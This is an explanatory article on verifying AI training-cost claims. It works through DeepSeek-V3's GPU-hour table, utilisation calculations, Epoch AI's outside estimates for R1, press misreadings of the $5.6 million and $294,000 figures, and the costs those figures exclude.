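# Checking AI developers' claims of cheaper training: DeepSeek-V3 and after

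## What did DeepSeek claim about V3, and what can such a claim mean?

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI in its trading. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, date the split to May 2023 and note that High-Flyer funded the new company itself. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. DeepSeek also reported a training cost of $5.576 million, a small fraction of what many investors and engineers thought such a model had to cost.

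AI developers fairly often claim to have trained a strong model with far less computation or money than their rivals needed. The truth of such claims matters to investors, who want to know how many chips the industry will go on buying, and to governments that restrict chip exports and want to know whether the restrictions work. The V3 figure is the best documented case because DeepSeek published a good deal about the training run behind it and many people then argued about what the figure meant.

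### The table in the technical report

The figure comes from a small table near the front of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Developers train AI models on chips called GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 chip, to comply with American export rules. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

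Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. V3's pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Context extension is further training that lets the model handle longer inputs, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000 for V3. Post-training shapes the finished model's behaviour. DeepSeek did this with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a higher score. Pre-training took about 96 percent of the GPU hours and post-training about 0.2 percent, so disputes over the total are nearly always about pre-training.

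The hours are consistent with DeepSeek's other numbers. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion took 2,664,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that is about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, which agrees with its statement that pre-training took less than two months. DeepSeek also reports that it never had to rewind the run to an earlier point and restart from there, a common way for large runs to waste chip time. This agreement is weak evidence, since invented numbers could also add up, but it does rule out a carelessly calculated total.

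The dollar figures are less firm than the GPU-hours. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, regardless of what it actually paid to use the chips. At $1.50 an hour the same run comes to $4.2 million, and at $3 to $8.4 million. Rental is also only one way to price a run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training GPT-4 cost OpenAI about $40 million, counting electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Buying that hardware had cost about $800 million, so honest answers about what a run cost can differ by a factor of twenty, depending on what they count. Pricing training runs at public cloud rates gave totals about twice as high, on average, as the method behind the $40 million estimate.

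Directly after the total, DeepSeek says that the figure covers only the "official training" of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a model to measure its effect. The table therefore covers the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produced the released model, but not the experiments DeepSeek used to decide how to set it up. This caveat is clear, but the wording around it can suggest a broader reading. The abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without qualification, and the sentence just before the caveat refers to "our total training costs".

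### From arithmetic to money

To see what could make such a number small, it helps to follow the chain from the model's design to the bill. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its training compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, which researchers count in FLOP, single operations such as one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP per second is a speed, and people often mix up the two.)

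Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind that research group's database of AI models, gives the usual rule for models that process text. Producing a prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. The sum is six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

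The rule needs one adjustment for V3, which is a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* describes one expert that handles every token and 256 others, of which eight are active for any given token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them, and the rule of six applies to these active parameters. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters on every token would need about eighteen times as much arithmetic for the same text.

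A chip's specification states a peak speed, and no large training run reaches it, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run does achieve on the model's own arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. With that, the whole chain fits on one line:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × price per unit of time

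The division gives the chip time, and multiplying that by the rental price gives the cost. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use the same relation in reverse, estimating compute as training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation. One of Epoch AI's worked examples uses OpenAI's disclosure that its 2020 image model, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. That chip has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30 percent the run used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 2,500 days equal 60,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $120,000 at a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour. At 15 percent utilisation, the same amount of compute would have taken twice the chip time and cost $240,000.

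A developer can reach a low cost figure in several ways, and DeepSeek used more than one. The mixture of experts reduces the FLOP per token. DeepSeek did much of the run's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers (a format called FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which raises the chip's peak speed without changing the number of operations. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, raises utilisation by letting chips calculate while data is in transit. The price per chip-hour was an assumption. These distinctions are easy to lose in a single dollar amount, and they matter when people treat that amount as a measure of better methods.

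The identity also doesn't include the model's quality. A cheap run is only interesting if the resulting model is strong, so every claim of cheap training also depends on a measurement of performance, which has its own problems.

### How the table became a headline

In the text of its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2024) listed V3's size, the number of training tokens and the prices for customers, but left the training cost to the technical report. Readers found it there within hours. Willison (2024), in a weblog note from the same day titled *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called it by far the most interesting detail and concluded that it was now possible to train a 2024 frontier model for less than $6 million. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote of "a joke of a budget" in a post reproduced in Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 Achieves Frontier AI Performance at a Fraction of the Cost*. He compared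 V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours with the 30.8 million that Meta had used for its Llama 3 405B model, and described the difference as about 11 times less compute. GPU-hours measure chip time, so this is correct only if both developers got the same speed out of each chip. The trade press focused on the dollar figure, as in The Decoder's *Deepseek's $5.6M Chinese LLM wonder shakes up the AI elite*.

An early objection came from the Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, written before the wider public had noticed DeepSeek. It called the hours of a final run a very useful measure of efficiency, but said that pricing a model by them was deceptive. The article first said that the cited numbers were "not yet true". After a reader pointed to DeepSeek's caveat, its author added a note that the criticism was mostly aimed at the public reaction.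 So even a specialist who had read the technical report closely could confuse what DeepSeek had stated with what people were repeating.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released a second model, R1, which it built by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as on par with that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and listed a price of $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with the $60 OpenAI charged for o1. The announcement contains no training cost, and Patel and colleagues point out that the R1 paper does not disclose the compute either, so anyone who wanted a figure for the cost of DeepSeek's work had to use the V3 table.

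Journalists did go back to it, with mixed results. The Star's *How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley giants* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted on 24 January, carefully said that DeepSeek's engineers had needed about $6 million "in raw computing power". But it also quoted an investor, Chris Nicholson, who said that far more companies have $6 million to spend than have $100 million or $1 billion. His comparison treats the cost of one training run as the cost of entering the business.

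On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing close to $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW described as the biggest drop ever for a US company. By then DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's store. Much of that week's coverage attached V3's cost to R1's performance. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, reported that DeepSeek had developed its new model in two months for under $6 million, 3 to 5 percent of what o1 had reportedly cost, and then gave R1's benchmark results. Union of Arab Banks' *What's DeepSeek, China's AI startup sending shockwaves through global tech?* attributed the figure to a paper from the previous week, which would be the R1 paper, and contrasted it with the "multibillion-dollar AI budgets" of OpenAI and Google. Quartz distinguished the two models but wrote that V3 had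 cost $5.6 million "to train and develop", compared with the tens of billions that American companies were spending on chips. Interaksyon's *What is DeepSeek and why is it disrupting the AI sector?* (2025), a Reuters explainer, was more exact, referring to less than $6 million worth of computing power for V3's training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted on the day of the crash that "hype and misconceptions" were adding to the confusion.

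It is hard to judge how much of the fall the table caused. In March, *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) gave this "inconspicuous table buried in a paper" a key role. But the table had been public for a month when the shares fell, so it can hardly have been enough by itself. On the day of the fall, Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, stressed that the cost had been published with V3 over Christmas. It listed several reasons for the alarm, including the shock that a Chinese company had caught up, DeepSeek's low prices to users, and its success under American chip restrictions.

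By the end of January, the popular version of the claim was that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the $6 million at face value but disputed the comparison. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that the billions were companies' total spending. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, quoted in TheZvi's *DeepSeek*, thought the response was overblown, "especially in narratives around cost". Both men worked for competitors of DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls in the same essay, so neither is a neutral witness. But DeepSeek's own caveat also distinguished the cost of one run from a company's whole budget, so that distinction doesn't depend on their word.

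### Four claims in one number

The popular version runs together at least four claims:

- The final training run of V3 used about 2.8 million GPU-hours.
- Developing V3 cost about $6 million.
- DeepSeek's method needs far less compute than the best alternative to reach the same performance.
- The training methods of the whole field have leapt forward.

DeepSeek and commentators made different claims about V3, and each needs its own evidence. DeepSeek stated how many GPU-hours the training took and said its figures did not cover the cost of developing the model. It also called the training economical and compared V3's performance with that of other models, which is less specific than claiming a measured saving over the best rival method. The claim that the whole field had leapt forward came almost entirely from commentators.

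The test of the GPU-hours is whether the published design, the amount of text and the speed of the chips are compatible with the stated time. This test uses the identity above, and an outsider can fill in much of it. DeepSeek released V3's parameters for anyone to download, so outsiders can count them, but they can't check the number of training tokens, as Amodei remarked. Epoch AI went through the calculation and found no evidence of under-reporting. Some doubters instead cited a widely repeated statement by Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even if he was right, the total number of chips is evidence about what DeepSeek spent as a company and has little bearing on the table, because a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them for two months.

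Checking the development cost would require records of chip purchases, payrolls, experiments and failed runs, which developers seldom publish. When Cottier and colleagues estimated full development costs for four earlier models, including GPT-4, they had to guess how much compute went into experiments. They assumed that total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They then added pay for researchers and engineers, which, including company shares, made up between 29 and 49 percent of the total cost. Even complete records would not settle how much of the cost of earlier work to count toward V3, because that is a matter of convention. V3 reuses two central parts of DeepSeek's previous model, V2: its version of the mixture of experts, and a way of compressing the data that the model keeps in memory while it processes text. Patel and colleagues report that the compression method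 alone took a team several months.

Nicholson's remark about the many companies with $6 million to spend may be best read as a prediction about imitators. A company that already had DeepSeek's code, data and settings could skip most of the research and pay close to the cost of the training run alone. Interconnects argues that the cost figure would have been true at face value if DeepSeek had released its training data and code along with the model. DeepSeek released the parameters and a detailed description, which help an imitator, but the imitator would still have to work out much of the rest again.

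A claim that one method needs less compute than another requires a baseline, the model or method against which one measures the saving. The saving is naturally expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. If the old method needs 10 units of compute and the new one reaches the same score with 5, the gain is 2. Calculating it requires knowing how much compute each method used to reach the same performance. Meta had published its GPU-hours for Llama 3, but the American companies with the strongest models had offered little more than remarks. Lyons recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI had put the training of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and that Amodei had spoken of $100 million for current models and nearer $1 billion for some still in training. Neither explained whether his figures covered a single run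 or included experiments and salaries. Lyons says that dividing DeepSeek's figure by one of theirs compares apples with oranges.

Even a fair comparison of two whole models doesn't show where the saving came from, because the models differ in design, training text, number format and whatever they may have learned from other models' outputs. Researchers can credit the saving to a particular method only through controlled experiments, in which they train two versions of a model that differ only in that method.

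A leap by the whole field is the hardest of the four to support, because it has to be shown as a departure from a trend. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given performance, had been going on for years before V3. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given performance was falling by a factor of about four a year, so he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Checking his view requires a dated series of models with known compute and comparable scores, and some idea of what other developers could already do but had not disclosed. For example, DeepSeek presented its 8-bit training as the first validation of the technique on an extremely large model. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American labs had been training that way for some time. Those labs had published so little about their methods that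 the public could credit DeepSeek with discovering a technique they had used for years.

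## Can the reported computation be checked from outside?

Of the figures DeepSeek gave for V3's cost, the GPU-hours are the easiest for outsiders to test, because DeepSeek published nearly every quantity that links a model's parameters to its chip time. Outsiders can estimate how much computation the training required, divide it by the reported GPU-hours, and check whether the chips could have sustained that speed. If DeepSeek had left most of its chip time out of the table, the calculated speed would be implausibly high.

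### How fast did the chips have to work?

The rule of six gives the arithmetic in V3's pre-training:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, which is 9.59 billion GPU-seconds. The average speed follows:

3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip

At that speed each chip's share of the work comes to about 1,540 tokens a second.

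Nvidia sold the H800 in two forms with different peak speeds, so the utilisation implied by 343 trillion operations per second depends on which one DeepSeek used. The PCIe card, which plugs into a standard server slot, can do about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The SXM module, which sits on a dedicated board, can do about 1,980 trillion. In its January 2025 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe card and calculated a utilisation of about 23 percent. Using the SXM module's peak instead lowers the figure to 17 percent.

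The lower figure is probably right. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes servers in which NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast connections between neighbouring chips, join eight GPUs, as they do in SXM servers. The Next Platform also presumed the SXM version in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, published the week of the Nvidia crash. DeepSeek's own engineers largely confirmed this in May 2025, when Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) referred to the "H800 GPU SXM architecture we currently use" in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper on the hardware behind the model.

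Even the 17 percent figure needs some care, because the run mixed number formats. DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which double a chip's theoretical speed over 16-bit, but kept several parts of the model at higher precision, including attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones). The same 343 trillion operations per second is 35 percent of the SXM module's 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion. The usual range for large runs is 30 to 50 percent, but that probably reflects mostly 16-bit training, since Zhao and colleagues know of no open large model before V3 that had trained in 8 bits. V3's chips were therefore slow for an 8-bit run but about normal for a 16-bit one.

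Checking the reported computation against the chip's peak speed is a better test than checking whether DeepSeek's own numbers agree, because the peak speed comes from Nvidia and DeepSeek could not adjust it.

The peak also sets a minimum number of GPU-hours. SXM chips running constantly at their 8-bit peak would need about 460,000 GPU-hours for 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 50 percent utilisation they would need about 920,000, which would cost $1.8 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek reported nearly six times the minimum, so a company inventing an impressive number could have claimed considerably fewer GPU-hours without breaking any physical limit.

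The calculation also helps test the suspicion that the real total was much larger. If pre-training had taken ten times the reported GPU-hours with the same model and text, the chips would have averaged under 2 percent of their 8-bit peak. That is hard to believe of engineers who wrote at length about keeping their chips busy. If the hours were far higher, the amount of arithmetic probably was too, which would mean that the model trained on much more text than reported.

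### What the factor of six leaves out

The rule of six counts only operations on the model's parameters, so it leaves out the part of attention in which the model compares tokens with one another. That work per token grows with the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the rule of six. Using their count raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the speed per chip to 386 trillion FLOP per second, and the utilisation to 19 percent of the SXM module's 8-bit peak.

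DeepSeek's chips also did some work twice. Training normally stores many intermediate results for updating the parameters. To save memory, DeepSeek discarded some of these and recalculated them when needed, at what it describes as a minor overhead. By convention, utilisation excludes this repeated work because it doesn't train the model any further.

Another omission is multi-token prediction. During training, V3 also learned to predict the token after the next one, using an extra module with one layer, compared with 61 in the main model. The 37 billion active parameters don't include this module, which users can discard after training. It probably added a few percent to the training computation.

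These corrections all raise the speed at which the chips must have worked, but too little to affect the test. Even a 25 percent correction would leave the chips at about 22 percent of their 8-bit peak.

### Why was the run so expensive?

Epoch AI argued that DeepSeek's numbers are "if anything high" for a model of this design, and that with utilisation at only 23 percent, the puzzle is why the training cost so much rather than so little. The corrected utilisation of 17 percent makes the high cost slightly harder to explain.

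Epoch AI's answer was the traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Inside the model, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers, and whenever it reaches a layer with experts, that list has to travel to the GPUs that hold its eight chosen experts. Epoch AI estimated the volume like this:

2 bytes × 7,168 numbers × 8 experts × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

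Epoch AI then assumed, pessimistically, that all of this data crosses InfiniBand, the slower network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each of the 2,048 chips. The transfer would take 11 days and 7 hours. That covers only sending data to the experts while the model is making its prediction. The experts' results must also come back, and the later stage, in which training corrects the parameters, needs its own transfers. Epoch AI thought that with these included, communication alone could easily take longer than the entire 55-day run.

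DeepSeek's papers explain how it avoided this. It restricted each token to experts in at most four servers, sent the token once to each of those servers, and used the faster NVLink connections to pass it on to the right chips inside. Epoch AI had assumed eight separate transfers, so this at least halves the InfiniBand traffic in its calculation. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers Epoch AI had assumed, which halves the traffic again. Together these measures reduce the 11 days to under three. DualPipe overlapped the remaining traffic with calculation.

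DeepSeek reports that communication between servers would have taken about as long as the calculation if the two had not overlapped. To manage this traffic, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, which were then unavailable for training arithmetic. Low utilisation is to be expected under these conditions, and it makes the reported hours more believable because an invented run might well have looked more efficient.

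The Next Platform found plenty of clever engineering in the technical report but was "very skeptical" that DeepSeek had trained V3 from scratch on such a small cluster, and said this would be hard to accept until someone else repeated it. The publication also suspected that DeepSeek's network adapters ran at only 100 gigabits per second. But the technical report's figure of 50 gigabytes per second equals 400 gigabits, and Zhao and colleagues confirm that each server had eight 400-gigabit adapters. At the slower speed, Epoch AI's 11 days would have become 45, a serious problem for DeepSeek's account.

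The Next Platform estimated that repeating the run would take less than two months on 2,048 H100s, and it was right that large companies could easily afford this. A successful repeat would be strong evidence that the stated run is possible, but it would need training text as good as DeepSeek's and could not show what DeepSeek itself had done. Partial tests are cheaper. DeepSeek has since released its code for sending tokens to experts and multiplying 8-bit matrices, so an engineer with similar chips can measure how fast those pieces run.

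Other doubters thought V3 seemed too good for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and scored clearly lower. Epoch AI attributed the gap to V3's better design and perhaps better data. Performance is only an indirect check on chip time, because using it requires already knowing how much methods have improved.

### What the released model can prove

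Anyone can download V3's parameters and count them. Epoch AI did a quick version of this from the settings file that comes with the model. V3 has 58 layers with experts, each of those layers has 256 experts to choose from, and each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers:

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion

The experts hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, leaving about 17 billion for everything else, which every token uses. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, or one in 32, and so about 20 billion of the experts' parameters. Adding the other 17 billion gives roughly 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek stated. Outsiders therefore don't have to trust DeepSeek about the amount of arithmetic per token.

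Outsiders have to trust the developer about the number of training tokens, which Amodei called unverifiable. A model's parameters have the same size and shape whether it was trained on 1 trillion tokens or 30 trillion.

Suppose V3 trained on 29.6 trillion tokens, twice the number DeepSeek reported. The computation would also double, to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the reported GPU-hours were still correct, each chip would have averaged 685 trillion FLOP per second.

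| Assumption | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Share of PCIe 8-bit peak | Share of SXM 8-bit peak | Share of SXM 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of six, reported tokens | 343 | 23% | 17% | 35% |
| DeepSeek's count of FLOP per token, reported tokens | 386 | 26% | 19% | 39% |
| Rule of six, twice the reported tokens in the same hours | 685 | 46% | 35% | 69% |

The speed test would catch a tenfold understatement of the tokens, because the chips would have had to run well above their peak. It can't catch a twofold one, which would require a utilisation of 35 percent in 8-bit arithmetic. That would be remarkable for a model with this much traffic between chips, but it is physically possible.

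A company that hid half of its tokens would more likely hide half of its GPU-hours too. In that case, the chips ran at the same 17 percent, pre-training took 5.3 million GPU-hours, and the table's total should have been about $10.9 million instead of $5.576 million. The numbers in the technical report would still be consistent with each other, and no one could detect the omission from the released parameters.

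This gap in the evidence is real but limited. For pre-training to have cost $100 million at the same speed and price, V3 would have needed about 278 trillion tokens, nearly 19 times the reported 14.8 trillion. Epoch AI considered the reported number reasonable and in line with other models of V3's size. An error of a factor of two would surprise few people in the field, but the error would have to be many times larger for V3's final training run to have cost as much as people believed the leading American models had.

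A failed training run also leaves no mark on the parameters of the run that succeeded. DeepSeek says it never rewound the run, and Zhao and colleagues describe a practice of testing each technique on smaller models before combining them in a single large run. If DeepSeek had instead abandoned a first attempt halfway, that attempt would have used another 1.3 million GPU-hours, or $2.7 million, and outsiders could not tell without some technical proof of how the training went.

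The parameters also don't reveal which chips were used, and the speed test can't distinguish H800s from H100s because both do arithmetic at the same speed. This matters more for export controls than for cost. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story from September 2025, notes that American officials had accused DeepSeek of having "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began, and that Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. V3's design is consistent with Nvidia's account, since DeepSeek put great effort into working around the H800's slower links between chips. But a company with a mixture of chips might have designed its model the same way.

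### R1 as a test of outside estimates

For V3, DeepSeek reported the GPU hours, and outsiders could only judge whether they were plausible. R1, the reasoning model released in January 2025, is a harder test because DeepSeek first released it without a figure for training compute. Epoch AI published an estimate within days, and DeepSeek disclosed the hours eight months later.

R1 starts from V3 Base, the version of V3 before post-training. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to it. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each of a set of questions, mostly in mathematics and programming. A program scored the answers, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. This produced an intermediate model, R1-Zero, which reasoned well but wrote badly and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3 Base, trained it on a small set of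 cleaned-up reasoning examples, and then used more reinforcement learning and about 800,000 further examples.

For the first and largest of these steps, Epoch AI had to work out how much text the model had produced. It read the number of training steps (about 8,000) and the average answer length (about 4,000 tokens) from the graphs in DeepSeek's paper. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI used 1,024 questions and 64 answers, the figures from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. It also replaced the factor of six with eight, because V3's attention needs an unusually large amount of arithmetic when the model generates text.

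8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

If the chips worked about as efficiently as in V3's pre-training, this would cost around $1 million. Epoch AI warned that its figure for the questions was the biggest source of uncertainty, and that the later steps might double the cost. It settled on $1 million for all of R1's added training and thought the true cost was about equally likely to be higher or lower.

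DeepSeek made its disclosure when *Nature* published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the training settings and puts the costs in a supplement. The expanded version of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes the same cost breakdown.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
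|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1, which agrees with the table. Epoch AI's estimate was about 3.4 times too high. That seems fairly good for an outside estimate made without a figure for the hours and with two settings taken from another project.

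The training settings, however, show that Epoch AI's estimate assumed far too many answers and far too little chip time for each. Guo and colleagues report that each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, while Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. Over the 10,400 steps that DeepSeek ran, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, roughly a hundredth of the 524 million in the estimate. If the rest of the estimate had been right, R1-Zero would have cost about $10,000. It cost $202,000, so each answer took about 20 times as much chip time as Epoch AI had assumed.

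Longer answers may account for some of this. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer for most of the training and 65,536 near the end, and the answers grew as training went on. But low utilisation must account for most of it. With an average of 4,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero's chips each performed about 17 trillion FLOP per second, under 1 percent of the SXM module's 8-bit peak. Doubling the average length raises this to about 2 percent at most. Epoch AI had considered utilisation as low as 5 percent and dismissed it as unrealistic.

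The published settings suggest why the chips did so little arithmetic. A model can process all the tokens of a training text at once, but it must write an answer one token at a time, and the chips then spend much of their time fetching data from memory. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192, each enough for 16 training steps, so the 10,400 steps required 650 batches. Over 198 hours, that averages about 18 minutes per batch. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI gave for DeepSeek's public R1 service, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. Chips that had finished shorter answers would often have had to wait for the longest ones. *DeepSeek-R1* describes repeated loading and unloading of models between the phases of each round. It also describes special measures to speed up the longest answers, which fits this explanation.

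Epoch AI's two large errors therefore ran in opposite directions and mostly cancelled. Someone who had known the correct settings in January but made the same assumption about utilisation would have got an answer about 20 times too low. Utilisation in pre-training falls within a fairly narrow range, so a reader can use it to judge a reported number of hours. In R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, utilisation fell far outside that range. An outside estimate for this kind of training needs much wider margins unless the developer publishes the hours.

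Even the fuller account of R1 leaves some details unexplained. DeepSeek says R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data. At 32 questions per step, that implies about 208,000 questions, but DeepSeek's table of training data lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. The table may describe R1's data rather than R1-Zero's. The discrepancy doesn't affect the GPU-hours, but only DeepSeek can explain it.

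### Why R1 did not cost $294,000

Much of the press treated the new total as the full cost of R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* reported that training cost $294,000 "all told" and compared this with Amodei's projection that a single model could one day cost $100 billion. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compared the figure with Sam Altman's remark that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about training models from scratch, while the $294,000 covers only the further training of a model DeepSeek already had.

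CTV News had the same problem in its headline. Both CTV News and TechSpot also described R1's training as 80 hours on 512 chips, leaving out the 198 hours for R1-Zero. At $2 per chip-hour, 80 hours comes to $82,000, little more than a quarter of the cost they gave. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that the figure leaves out the much larger cost of V3. It put that cost at anywhere from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, depending on the source, but didn't mention DeepSeek's own figure.

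By DeepSeek's accounting, pre-training V3 and extending its context took 2.783 million GPU-hours, and R1's added training took another 147,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 2.93 million GPU-hours comes to about $5.9 million, of which R1's added training accounts for $294,000, or 5 percent. Like the original V3 table, this total covers only the training itself. It omits, for example, trial runs on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek ran those on A100s, an older Nvidia chip that it had not previously acknowledged owning.

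## Which costs does the $5.6 million leave out?

DeepSeek acknowledges one kind of cost that the V3 table excludes, the experiments before the final training run, but doesn't say how many GPU-hours they used. The table also has no line for abandoned runs, data work, salaries or the purchase of chips. Outsiders have estimated several of these costs, mostly based on what other developers do.

### Experiments and failed runs

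Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and works on open models at the research institute Ai2, thought V3's pre-training experiments had probably used 2 to 4 times the compute that DeepSeek reported. If the baseline is the table's total, that is 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $11 million to $22 million at $2 an hour. Adding the final run brings the total to $17 million to $28 million.

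Lambert had no data from DeepSeek and inferred this range from common practice, which he describes as thousands of runs on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with up to 1 trillion tokens each. By the rule of six, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, about the amount that a common rule of thumb recommends for its size, takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A thousand such runs would add only 4 percent to V3's pre-training arithmetic. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, and a thousand of those would come to nearly 13 times V3's pre-training. Lambert's range is well between these extremes, so it is plausible, but the true figure depends on the mix of runs, which only DeepSeek knows. The number of experiments is also uncertain, since Gregory Allen, in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, spoke of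 hundreds rather than thousands.

Ablations belong to the same bill. Each one takes at least two training runs, one with the component and one without it.

Lambert's multiple covers only pre-training experiments. For post-training, he says his own team trained about 1,000 versions of Tülu 3 before it was satisfied with the method. A table like DeepSeek's would have included only one of them. If DeepSeek had needed 1,000 attempts at V3's post-training, each taking the 5,000 GPU-hours listed in its table, they would have used 5 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the table's total. The real total is probably far lower, because most trial runs are shorter or use smaller models. But the $10,000 that DeepSeek lists for post-training is a poor guide to what it cost to develop.

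DeepSeek's caveat doesn't mention abandoned large runs or unreleased models. Lambert would expect few of them, since small experiments are meant to keep developers from training full-size models for long if they don't work. He also left out DeepSeek's other projects, including an early version of R1 that produced training examples for V3.

### Data and salaries

Some later evidence on DeepSeek's costs comes from a leaked transcript that circulated in China in July 2026. It covers a four-hour meeting a couple of months earlier at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, published the full text but noted that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Bloomberg had not verified it either, but its report, carried by Fortune (2026), said DeepSeek had suspended a new round of fundraising, partly because online reports of Liang's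 comments had frustrated him. His reported frustration suggests that real remarks leaked, but it doesn't show that every number in the transcript is right.

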